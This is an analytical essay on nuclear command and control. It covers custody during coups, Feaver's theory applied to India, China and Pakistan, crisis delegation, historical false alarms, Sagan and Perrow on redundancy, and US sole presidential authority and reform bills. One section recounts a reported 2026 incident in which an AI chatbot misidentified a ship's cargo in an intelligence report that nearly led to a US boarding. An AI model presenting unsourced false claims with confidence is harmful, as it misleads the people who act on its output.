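Custody explains these outcomes better than coded locks, which do not clearly explain any of them. American crews, not the host countries' forces, held the bombs in 1974 and 2016, and both the Soviet Union and China moved weapons away from unrest. Moving weapons can create its own danger, as the crowd on the runway near Baku showed. The closest thing to a lock at Reggane was the assembly equipment in the test tower, which may have been there only for convenience.

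Dividing control among several people worked worst during the 1991 Soviet coup. Three officials had nuclear briefcases, and two of them backed the plot against the third. In terms of a k-of-n rule, which requires any k of n keyholders to agree, the coup was a common cause that compromised two keyholders and cut off the third's communications.

Loyalty was the most important factor in the two best-documented cases, Reggane and Moscow, but it was mixed with calculation. Thiry may have waited to see who would win, and the Soviet commanders doubted that the plotters could succeed. If officers resist a coup partly because they expect it to fail, their resistance will be weakest against a coup that is succeeding. In that case, the outcomes also depended on luck, because these coups were weak for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

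It also helped that most challengers wanted to govern or to bargain, and for that, having the weapons was worth more than using them. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Peter Feaver observes that control of the weapons becomes a symbol of who is in charge. He suggests that other governments might tell rivals for power that they will be judged by how safely they manage the arsenal, which would give each side a reason to secure it. He also sees the drawback that such a policy would have favoured the plotters in August 1991, because they held the weapons for three days.

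Seven episodes are too few to measure the risk. If each had carried a 35 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, all seven would have passed without it about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The true risk was surely much lower, but the count alone is not enough to establish that. The sample is also not random, because researchers chose cases in which something alarming seemed to have happened, and governments may have concealed others. No challenger ever gained a usable weapon, so researchers have no failure to compare with these cases and cannot tell which missing safeguard would lead to one. Sokolski adds that the people who know what the challengers intended often have reasons to embellish or lie.

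## How newer nuclear states divide authority, 1990s to 2026

In August 1991, coup plotters in Moscow cut the Soviet president off from the nuclear arsenal for three days. Analysts soon began to ask how such a crisis would unfold in a country with less money, weaker institutions and an army used to taking power. In the winter of 1992–93, Peter Feaver proposed a theory in *International Security* of how new nuclear states would control their weapons, but there was almost no evidence to test it against. India had tested one device, in 1974, Pakistan had tested none, and little was public about how either would control a weapon.

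### Two pressures on a new arsenal

Feaver argued that two pressures shape a command system. One is time-urgency, the degree to which leaders think the weapons must be ready for immediate use. It rises if war seems likely, if an enemy could destroy the weapons or command posts, and if the state plans to use nuclear weapons early. A country with a small arsenal, little territory and a nuclear-armed neighbour may fear losing its weapons before it can fire them. Feaver expected such a country to adopt delegative control, which gives commanders the ability to fire.

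The other pressure is distrust between civilians and soldiers. Feaver expected leaders to delegate if the army was strong and fairly independent but had stayed out of politics. If officers had staged coups, or if leaders had politicized the forces to prevent a coup, he expected assertive control, which reserves the ability to fire for top leaders. He reasoned that whoever holds nuclear weapons gains an advantage in an existing struggle for power.

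The two pressures push in opposite directions, and the theory does not predict which will prevail when both are high. This gap is serious because analysts worried most about states with both hostile neighbours and restless armies.

### The argument over small arsenals

Pessimists expected new nuclear states to build dangerous systems. Scott Sagan argued that military organizations favour offensive plans and rigid routines, and that many new nuclear states would lack civilians strong enough to check them. Pessimists also worried that a poorer state might have to choose between more warheads and better safeguards, whereas the superpowers had built their command systems with what Feaver called "virtually unlimited resources".

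Optimists such as Kenneth Waltz replied that any government has a powerful incentive to look after its nuclear weapons. In 1997 the political scientist Jordan Seng applied this reasoning to command and control in his article *Less Is More*. He argued that a state with a few dozen weapons can protect them by hiding them, so it does not have to be ready to fire within minutes. Its leaders therefore have less reason to delegate launch authority, and they can keep a close watch on a handful of sites.

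A small arsenal makes "never" easier to achieve and "always" harder, unless its owner can hide the weapons as Seng proposed. Suppose, hypothetically, that each weapon carries a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of unauthorized use. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 2,000 for an arsenal of 50 and about 1 in 20 for an arsenal of 5,000. But if a surprise attack destroys each weapon independently with probability 0.95, it eliminates all 50 about 8 percent of the time and all 5,000 practically never.

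Neither camp has been fully right. No smaller nuclear state is known to have had an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation, which favours the optimists. But a small arsenal has not always led to tight control. Britain leaves its submarine crews able to fire in peacetime, and Pakistan appears to have planned for field commanders to gain that ability in a crisis.

### India: civilians keep the parts

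India's official statements are brief. A 1999 draft doctrine reserved the release of nuclear weapons for "the highest political level". In January 2003, the government announced that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorize their use. It also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a major chemical or biological attack.

Most other information comes from scholars and retired officials. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux, 2021) draws on interviews with Indian officers and civilians to describe four levels of readiness: arming the weapons, dispersing them, mating them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. The prime minister's office must approve each one. At least until the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy kept the cores, a defence research agency kept the detonators and other parts,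 and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. The weapons probably also have coded locks, with the codes held centrally.

This resembles the American arrangement of the late 1940s, but Indian civilians went further in excluding soldiers. Before 1998 the air force was the only service that knew about the weapons programme, and its role was marginal. Arun Prakash, a retired head of the navy, told Arceneaux that politicians feared giving the military a means of challenging them at home. The three services take turns running the Strategic Forces Command, which operates the delivery systems. Many of its commanders go on to other posts, so a commander who defied civilians could lose a promotion.

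India keeps highly assertive control of its nuclear weapons, contrary to what Feaver's theory predicts. As Arceneaux pointed out in 2015, India should have been an easy case for the theory because it has never had a coup and has two nuclear-armed neighbours, and both conditions should lead to delegation.

The theory's failure in India is less complete than it looks, because Feaver's idea of a stable civil-military relationship required an army with considerable autonomy, and India's has little. Time-urgency also depends partly on a state's plans, and a government that intends to strike only in retaliation can wait. On this reading, the theory no longer fails in India, but it becomes harder to test, because an analyst who already knows the outcome can classify the country to fit it.

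India's newer missiles are weakening the physical separation between warheads and missiles. Crews store and carry these missiles in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, and fire them from the same canisters. Submarine missiles also have to carry their warheads on patrol. In its 2025 yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) inferred from this equipment that India might be starting to keep some warheads on their launchers in peacetime. The Indian government has not confirmed this.

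Balraj Nagal, who led India's Strategic Forces Command from 2008 to 2010, told Arceneaux that the new systems were a "natural evolution". Other former officials expected codes and procedures to keep civilians in control. No public source shows whether a submarine crew needs a code from shore. If the code is on board, the government has already delegated the ability to fire.

### China: the party keeps the warheads

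Chinese nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, whose chairman is Xi Jinping, the leader of the Communist Party. The commission commands the missile force directly. In November 2025 the government repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

China has historically kept its warheads apart from its missiles and spread them over several locations. Outsiders know about this storage system mainly from research on Chinese military publications. According to Arceneaux, a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party in the armed forces, oversees the warheads at the storage sites. The commissar hands them to missile units only on orders from the Central Military Commission and the party's top leaders. The weapons probably also have coded locks, either designed in China or developed with Russian help.

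Both of Feaver's pressures were strong in China. The arsenal was small and exposed to a first strike by the Soviet Union and later by the United States, while the party had long distrusted independent military power. Its leaders kept assertive control and accepted the risk of losing their weapons in an attack. The distrust may well persist, as Xi has removed two successive commanders of the missile force since 2023, officially for corruption and breaches of discipline.

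China's alert practice seems to be changing faster than its command system. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields and was developing the ability to launch on warning of an attack. SIPRI has estimated since 2024 that about two dozen Chinese warheads may be mounted on missiles in peacetime. Beijing has confirmed neither claim, and a missile in a silo may not have a warhead on it. But launch on warning leaves only minutes to fire, too little time to bring warheads from distant tunnels, so the missiles assigned to it would need to have their warheads already mounted.

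### Pakistan: the army keeps the codes

Pakistan announced its National Command Authority in February 2000. The prime minister chairs it, but military officers lead its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division. The army has run the weapons programme since General Zia ul-Haq took power in 1977. When Benazir Bhutto became prime minister in 1988, she had to promise not to change nuclear policy.

The law has since moved closer to practice. Arceneaux noted that the chairman of the joint chiefs could replace the prime minister at the head of the command authority if civilian leaders were incapacitated or compromised. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 abolished the chairman's post and made the army chief head of all the armed forces. It also created the post of commander of a new National Strategic Command. The prime minister must appoint an army officer to this post on the army chief's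 recommendation. The prime minister still chairs the command authority, but has even less independent influence over the people who would carry out its orders.

In peacetime, Pakistan is thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, and the warheads' cores apart from their detonators. Some analysts cited by Arceneaux estimate that the components are no more than ten kilometres apart and may be at a single site.

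Khalid Kidwai, who headed Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division until 2013, has said that the country's own coded locks need a twelve-digit code. The longest American codes are the same length, but code length does not show how hard a lock is to bypass. Outside specialists think the Pakistani locks are fairly simple devices that block a part of the weapon, and that technical teams at the bases could bypass them.

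Former Pakistani insiders have described a system that could launch weapons without orders from the capital. Feroz Hassan Khan, who served in the Strategic Plans Division, wrote in 2003 that the custodians must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch even if no order reached them. A year later Mahmud Durrani, a retired general, suggested that military bases held the codes and that officers there could assemble the codes at their commanders' direction. These statements are better evidence than outsiders' guesses, but they are more than twenty years old, and Khan and Durrani may have wanted India to believe that destroying the command authority would not prevent retaliation.

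The United States offered Pakistan its own lock technology. According to Arceneaux, Pakistan refused because it feared the Americans would hide something in the locks to disable its weapons. Britain turned down a similar offer because it preferred to trust its navy.

Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile adds to the pressure to delegate authority. India spends several times as much as Pakistan on defence, and its army has studied plans for quick, limited attacks across the border. Kidwai said in 2015 that Pakistan had built the Nasr to close the "space for conventional war" that some Indians thought they had found. The missile has a range of about 60 kilometres, so it has to be near the fighting, where its crew could lose contact with headquarters or be overrun. Leaders must therefore authorise its use early or accept that they may be unable to use it at all.

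| State | Pressure to delegate | Pressure to keep control | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Two nuclear-armed neighbours, eased by a policy of striking second | No coups, but civilians exclude the army | Assertive |
| China | Small force long exposed to a first strike | Party distrust of independent military power | Assertive |
| Pakistan | Stronger army next door and short-range weapons | Coups, extremism and political rivalry | Central in peacetime, delegated in a crisis |

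Pakistan is harder to classify than the table suggests. Feaver's terms assume that civilians decide whether to trust soldiers, but in Pakistan soldiers control the weapons, and they distrust civilian rivals, militants and possible traitors in their own ranks. The classification also affects how well Pakistan fits Feaver's prediction that coups lead to assertive control. In 2015 Arceneaux described Pakistan's control as strongly delegative, which clearly contradicts the prediction. Arceneaux's later work places it between delegative and assertive, which contradicts the prediction only partly.

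### Control that changes during a crisis

The later work shares Narang's focus on when a state delegates authority rather than whether it does. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux (2019) classified command systems by when delegation occurs and added a type called conditional control.

| Type | When commanders get the ability to fire | Storage and locks before that | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
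| Delegative | In peacetime | Assembled weapons with few or no locks | Accident or unauthorized use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Parts close together, with locks that crews can bypass | Unwanted escalation |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis, perhaps after heavy fighting | Parts far apart, or locks that need central codes | Decapitation |

Arceneaux explains a state's choice by asking first whether it has a neighbour with a much stronger conventional army, then whether its government faces serious threats at home, and finally, if the answer to both is no, how much autonomy its military has.

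A state that faces only a foreign threat should delegate authority over its nuclear weapons in peacetime, to convince its neighbour that even a limited invasion could turn nuclear. A state that faces only a domestic threat should keep control until late in a crisis. A state that faces both should keep tight control in peacetime and delegate early in a crisis. A state that faces neither will delegate if its military is autonomous, as Britain did, but not if its military is weak, as in India.

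This fills the gap in Feaver's theory. China and Pakistan both feared a nuclear first strike and had reasons for distrust at home, but only Pakistan had to fear that a neighbour's tanks would cut the country in two. A government can respond to the threat of a nuclear strike by hiding its weapons and retaliating later. This approach is little help against an invasion, because nuclear weapons can deter an invader only if it thinks somebody might use them before the war is lost.

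By Arceneaux's count, the theory correctly predicts nine of ten cases. But almost all of these arrangements already existed when Arceneaux wrote, and a theory with three yes-or-no questions can be made to fit ten cases fairly easily. North Korea is a better test because so little is known about its system. The theory predicts conditional control there, and the country's 2022 law on automatic retaliation is at least compatible with that.

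### Which timing is most dangerous

In the 2023 essay, Arceneaux worries most about states that give commanders the ability to fire early in a crisis. Moving warheads to missiles may be defensive, but the other side can easily mistake it for preparation to attack, and so strike first. Officers also gain influence over nuclear operations just as political leaders are trying to calm the crisis and both sides are short of reliable information. A government could therefore set off a nuclear war by approaching a line that its enemy considers vital, without crossing it.

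Arceneaux considers late delegation the safest for everyone except, perhaps, the state that practises it, which could lose its weapons before releasing them. But this weakness can also endanger others. John Steinbruner argued that a vulnerable command invites attack, and an enemy that sees weapons still locked away may want to strike while it can. A state that delegates late must still make the same alarming preparations, but during a war rather than before one.

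The case for delegating late is that most crises end before heavy fighting begins. Suppose a state goes through 100 crises and only ten lead to heavy fighting. If it delegates early in every crisis, with a 1 percent risk of unwanted use each time, it can expect one unwanted use on average. If it waits until heavy fighting begins, the expected number falls to half, even if the risk rises to 5 percent each time because a war is under way. Late delegation would be worse only if it were more than ten times as risky on each occasion. The calculation leaves out any first strikes that the delay provokes, which were Steinbruner's concern.

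### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Three days of drone, missile and artillery attacks followed. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. The same day Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister then said no meeting was scheduled, and a ceasefire began that afternoon.

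If Pakistan had gone further and adopted conditional control, the command authority would probably have ordered crews to assemble the warheads and mount them on missiles. This might have taken hours rather than days, because the parts are probably stored close together. Nasr batteries would have moved towards the border. Once officers at the bases had received the codes or prepared to bypass the locks, a commander who lost contact with Rawalpindi could have fired. Preventing an unauthorized launch would then have depended on each unit's discipline, whereas earlier such a launch would have required several groups to conspire.

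Indian satellites and aircraft might have seen the convoys. India's leaders would then have had to decide whether Pakistan was preparing to attack or trying to deter an invasion, and the safest time to strike the warheads would have been before they reached the launchers. Pakistan could also have misread India's attack on Nur Khan. India presumably meant to hit an air base, but officers at the nearby headquarters could have taken the attack for the start of a decapitation strike, which would have been a strong reason to release the weapons.

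As far as the public record shows, none of this happened. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, reportedly told members of parliament that the conflict had stayed conventional and that Pakistan had made no nuclear signals. Preparations may have escaped notice, or both governments may have preferred to keep them quiet. But if Misri's account is right, Pakistan held back through four days of attacks, some of them on important air bases, so "early in a crisis" may be later than it sounds. India sent no ground forces across the border, and an advancing army is the threat that delegation is supposed to deter. Feroz Hassan Khan has estimated that India could achieve a decisive breakthrough in one to two weeks of fighting. The pressure to release the weapons would probably have come during that fighting, but the crisis ended before it began.

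### What separate storage buys and what it costs

Keeping warheads away from missiles, or cores away from detonators, is a strong form of negative control. A rogue missile crew has no working nuclear weapon to fire, and a thief has to raid two places. Unlike a coded lock, separation also gives some protection against a mistaken order, because someone may discover the error during the hours of assembly.

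Storing a weapon's parts separately makes it harder to steal, but it can also make the force slow to assemble and easier to destroy. Suppose thieves have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting into any one store. If they need parts from two stores with separate guards, the chance falls to one in a million. Now suppose an enemy attack destroys each store with probability 0.3 and blocks the road between them with probability 0.2. A complete weapon in a single store survives with probability 0.7. A divided weapon is usable only if both stores and the road survive, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39.

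The protection depends on keeping the two parts far apart. If both sit behind the same fence, one corrupt guard commander could defeat the separation, and an enemy could destroy both with one bomb. Pakistan may have accepted these risks in exchange for faster assembly. Long distances are also risky, because the weapons have to travel by road or rail during a crisis, when accidents, ambushes and misunderstandings are most likely.

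A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles risks losing them in an attack before it can use them. It can reduce that risk by hiding the warheads, burying them deep or deciding that it can retaliate days after an attack. China and India relied on some mix of these for decades. Both are now building missiles that make sense only with the warhead attached, and those weapons will have to rely on coded locks instead of separate storage to prevent unauthorized use. The locks may stop a thief or a disobedient crew as well as separate storage did, but they won't give a government the hours in which it could discover that it had been wrong about an attack.

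## Genuine orders that are mistaken: false alarms and presidential authority, 1973 to 2026

The United States and Russia gave up those hours decades ago for much of their arsenals. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) reports that, by some accounts, each still kept about a third of its strategic weapons ready for immediate launch in 2008. A president can order these weapons to fire while enemy missiles are still in flight, which American officials call "launch under attack". The term implies better evidence than "launch on warning" does, usually agreement between satellites and radars, but the president still gives the order before any enemy warhead has exploded. If the warning is false, the order is genuine but mistaken, and checking the codes will not reveal the error.

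### How the minutes run out

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its engines within about a minute, and warning officers then have about three minutes to judge whether the signal is real. Reaching the president and explaining the options takes about five more. After the president decides, it takes about three minutes to send and check the order, and about five for the American missiles to leave their silos and get clear. These rough figures add up to 17 minutes, which leaves the president about 13 to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might reach Washington in 12 minutes. After the same nine minutes of detection, assessment and briefing, the president would have three left to decide and give the order.

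The crews would use little of this time. Ford cites an estimate that late in the Cold War 90 percent of the Minuteman force could launch within three minutes of an authenticated order. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes what must happen before the order, where most of the difficulty lies. Officers must find the president, confirm the president's identity, and explain the enemy's likely purpose along with the casualties and fallout each response would cause. The president may want advisers who are hard to reach. James Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attacks. After watching many exercises, he thinks a president would very likely still be uncertain when the time came to decide.

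Neither country has committed itself to firing on a warning. Ford points out that critics and defenders of high alert often argue about different things, because critics describe the ability to fire on a warning while defenders deny that there is a policy of doing so. Both governments spent billions on submarines and other forces that can survive an attack, so that their leaders would not have to fire first or lose everything. American strategists have long regarded a fixed policy of launching on warning as dangerous. Albert Wohlstetter, one of the most influential, warned that it would "increase the nightmare possibility of nuclear war by mistake". But the United States has never ruled the option out, because officials think uncertainty about it complicates an enemy's planning.

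### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from the training tape mentioned earlier. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and about ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alarm ended after about six minutes.

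A failed 46-cent computer chip caused the next false alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to prove that the lines were working. Each message had the form of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific command's airborne post took off from Hawaii. But the totals changed erratically, different command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors again showed no attack. The same thing happened three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault.

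Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when the aide called back to say it was a false alarm. Gates dated this to 1979, but the 1979 alarm came during the working day in Washington, so the hour fits the June 1980 alarm better.

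On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes this as a decision not to alert them. By Petrov's own account, he did telephone them, but to report a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had seen nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Some specialists doubt that Soviet commanders would have launched on satellite data alone, whatever Petrov had said. Still, the report came when relations with Washington were very tense, and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September.

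On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never got to the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on. He said the next day that he had used it for the first time. Officers followed the rocket for several minutes until they could see that it was heading away from Russia. It is unclear how close Yeltsin came to a decision, because relations with Washington were good and he may have exaggerated the episode afterwards.

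### Can an organization prevent its own accidents?

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* tests two theories about dangerous technologies against the nuclear record. High-reliability theory came mainly from Berkeley scholars who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power stations that had remarkably few accidents. They credited overlapping safeguards, leaders who put safety first, a strong culture of care among the staff, and constant learning from mistakes and exercises. They thought an organization that does all this can run a hazardous system safely for a very long time.

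The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that have both interactive complexity, where small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

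Sagan expected the nuclear record to support the optimists, since no weapon had gone off by accident and no false alarm had started a war. But he found many more dangerous incidents in the archives than he had expected, and he concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. He added that organizations learn less than they should for a political reason, because officers whose careers depend on a clean record have an incentive to call an incident minor, blame an operator or keep quiet.

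The causes of the four alarms support Perrow's argument, because each involved a precaution that failed in a way its planners could not easily have predicted. In 1979 a training aid meant to make crews more reliable produced a convincing false warning of an attack. In 1980 the fault spread through messages sent only to show that the warning lines worked. Soviet engineers had chosen an orbit from which their satellites would see missiles against black space, to keep out reflected sunlight, but in September 1983 that angle let the sunlight in. Norway's notice in 1995 was meant to prevent a false alarm.

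The way the false alarms were stopped partly supports the optimists. In 1979 and 1980, officers followed procedure and compared the processed warning with the sensors behind it, so the safeguard worked as designed. NORAD also learned from the errors, moving its software testing to a separate site after 1979 and ending its use of test messages that looked like attacks after 1980. The 1983 case is less reassuring, since Petrov relied on a guess about how Americans would start a war, and he later said that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

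Sagan's most useful idea for designers is that redundancy, the practice of adding backups in case one safeguard fails, can make a system less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three ways this can happen. Extra safeguards may share a flaw or interfere with each other, so that the backup becomes a new cause of failure. They may make people careless, because each person assumes that somebody else is checking. Or they may embolden leaders to run the safer system closer to its limits, as when coded locks encouraged the Pentagon to spread its weapons more widely.

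The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 is an example of the first. It was circling there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if Strategic Air Command suddenly lost contact with the base, it would know whether the cause was an attack or a broken communications line. If the plane had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, both the radar and the aircraft would have stopped reporting, and American officers would have had good evidence of a Soviet strike.

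A second officer checking for errors can add almost no protection if each officer relaxes because the other is there. If a careful officer working alone catches 90 of every 100 errors, 10 get through. Two equally careful officers working separately would miss only 1. But if each relaxes and catches only 70, together they would miss 9.

The alarms also came at times when officers had good reason to be sceptical. An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on a quiet day the chance of a surprise attack is one in a million and the chance of a serious false alarm is one in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would then be real. If a crisis raised the chance of attack that day to one in a hundred, the same alarm would be real about ten times out of eleven. The officers who dismissed the 1979 alarm would have been right to take it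 far more seriously during the Cuban missile crisis, even though it would still have been false. A Senate inquiry counted nearly 150 warnings that needed evaluation in the 18 months to June 1980, but a period of that length without a crisis provides little evidence of how the system would behave during one.

Ford borrows Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls" for the difficulty of telling whether good safeguards or good luck prevented a disaster. The four cases support the limited conclusion that errors in warning are probably unavoidable, as Perrow thought, but turn into disasters only when nobody has time to check other evidence. Launch under attack takes away that time, which makes the system more tightly coupled than it needs to be.

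### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

A more recent false warning came from an AI chatbot rather than a faulty sensor. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the chatbot's role that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

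According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

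The failure had the same form as a mistaken launch order, although nobody was about to fire a nuclear weapon. The commanders had real authority, and the people preparing to board had real instructions. In 1979 officers could see that the warning came from a computer and knew which radar stations to call. The 2026 report looked like any other, so its readers had no reason to suspect that its central claim had no human source. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without explaining where they came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

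Keating takes the case as a sign that a human in the loop offers limited protection, since humans approved every step. That is right about the analyst and the commanders, but other people caught the error, and they had time to because a ship is slow. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that similar errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources, and that the services have no common standard for finding them. In a crisis, a mistaken report like the one in this case could make a false missile alarm easier to believe. Isabelle Williams wants fail-safe reviews to look for this kind of influence.

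### Major Hering's question

A mistaken order can also start with the president. Under the US rule of sole authority, the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Advisers may give their opinions if the president asks for them. The two-person rule applies to the crews and the officers who send the order, but not to anyone above them.

In late 1973, as the Watergate scandal threatened Richard Nixon's presidency, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Hering, a decorated rescue pilot with more than twenty years' service, asked an instructor how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. When he got no answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show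 "acceptable qualities of leadership".

At his hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being and an officer's oath obliged him to do what was right for the country. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty, who commanded Strategic Air Command at the time, later said Hering had set his own conditions for turning the key. Hering denied this and said he would always have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience if nobody could tell him what checks existed on the president.

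The Air Force had a serious reason for its position. Launch officers could not judge the president's state of mind from underground, and if each waited to be satisfied about it, an enemy might doubt that retaliation would come. But Hering had asked about checks higher up, and there were none.

### Schlesinger, Kehler and Milley

Senior officials have twice tried to fill this gap informally. According to press accounts published within weeks of Nixon's resignation in August 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on any unusual order from the White House, especially a nuclear one. No written instruction has come to light, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have checked before carrying out an order from Nixon. If the accounts are accurate, Schlesinger was asking officers to treat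 a president's valid order as incomplete, although no law gave him that power.

On 14 November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the authority to use nuclear weapons, the first on the subject in 41 years. President Donald Trump had been threatening North Korea, and some senators said they feared an impulsive order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, testified that officers must refuse an unlawful order. Asked what would happen if a commander objected and the president insisted, he said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that a president could replace a commander or defense secretary who refused.

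Peter Feaver, the third witness, distinguished two situations that people often confuse in this debate. In one, the military wakes the president with news of an attack, and the president has minutes to choose from prepared options. The system was built for this situation, in which hesitation looks like failure. In the other, the president wakes the military and demands a strike that nobody has proposed. Feaver thought this demand was less likely to end in a launch than critics feared, because it would surprise many people, whose questions would cause delay.

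The next informal check came on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask what would prevent an unstable president from launching a strike. According to *Peril*, a 2021 book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, Milley then called in the officers of the Pentagon's command centre, went over the launch procedure and told them he had to be part of it, whoever gave the order. He had each officer confirm that they understood.

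Milley told the Senate that September that he had only reminded the officers of the existing procedure. He said the chairman is not in the chain of command but is in the chain of communication, and that he was not qualified to assess a president's mental health. On this account he did nothing improper, since the procedure provides for a conference with senior advisers. The instruction would have exceeded his authority if it meant that officers should hold a valid order until he joined the call, because the chairman by law advises the president and commands no one. The difference would have mattered only if Trump had given an order and declined to consult anyone.

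Both episodes may have made the country safer for a few days. But each depended on one official's opinion of the president, and a less scrupulous official could use the same method to block an order to retaliate. Because the arrangements were secret, neither Congress nor the president could object to them at the time.

### What a legal refusal can do

Members of the US armed forces must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. The law of war applies to nuclear weapons, so an order to destroy a city for no military purpose would be unlawful. But military law presumes that an order is lawful, and anyone who refuses one risks a court martial.

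The presumption is especially strong for a nuclear order. Military lawyers review the standing war plans in advance, and a launch crew receives only a message that selects one of them, without learning why the president chose it or what has happened in the world. The head of Strategic Command and the officers on the conference call know more and could object, and their refusal might at least delay an unplanned strike. Lewis and Tertrais thought such a refusal possible in peacetime but much less likely in a crisis.

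Refusing orders on legal grounds offers some protection against a reckless president but almost none against one deceived by a false alarm. A president who sincerely believes that hundreds of warheads are on their way is responding to an apparent attack, and an order to retaliate against military targets would probably look lawful to everyone who received it. The order would not be a crime, even though its results would be catastrophic.

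### A second consent, or more time

The reform proposals follow Feaver's distinction. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, a political scientist and a law professor at Columbia University, proposed in 2017 and 2018 that two officials should certify any order to use nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense would confirm that the order was valid and came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Neither would judge whether it was wise. The requirement would not apply once an enemy nuclear attack was under way, so it would not delay a response when there were only minutes to decide.

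A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate), would go further. It would forbid spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Senator Edward Markey, its Senate sponsor, argued in the findings of a 2025 amendment that a nuclear first strike is a major act of war, that only Congress can declare war, and that a first strike without a declaration would therefore violate the Constitution. Defenders of presidential power reply that presidents have ordered many attacks without a declaration and that Congress cannot direct the commander-in-chief's choice of weapons.

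The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* defines a strike as first use if the president orders it before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have given a required confirmation, according to PolicySoup's summary. They must confirm a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies, according to Congress Docket's page on the bill. The bill would effectively prohibit launch under attack if missiles in flight do not yet count as a strike, since Congress could not vote in time. If they do count, the two officials could rely on the same false warning and confirm a strike that had not happened.

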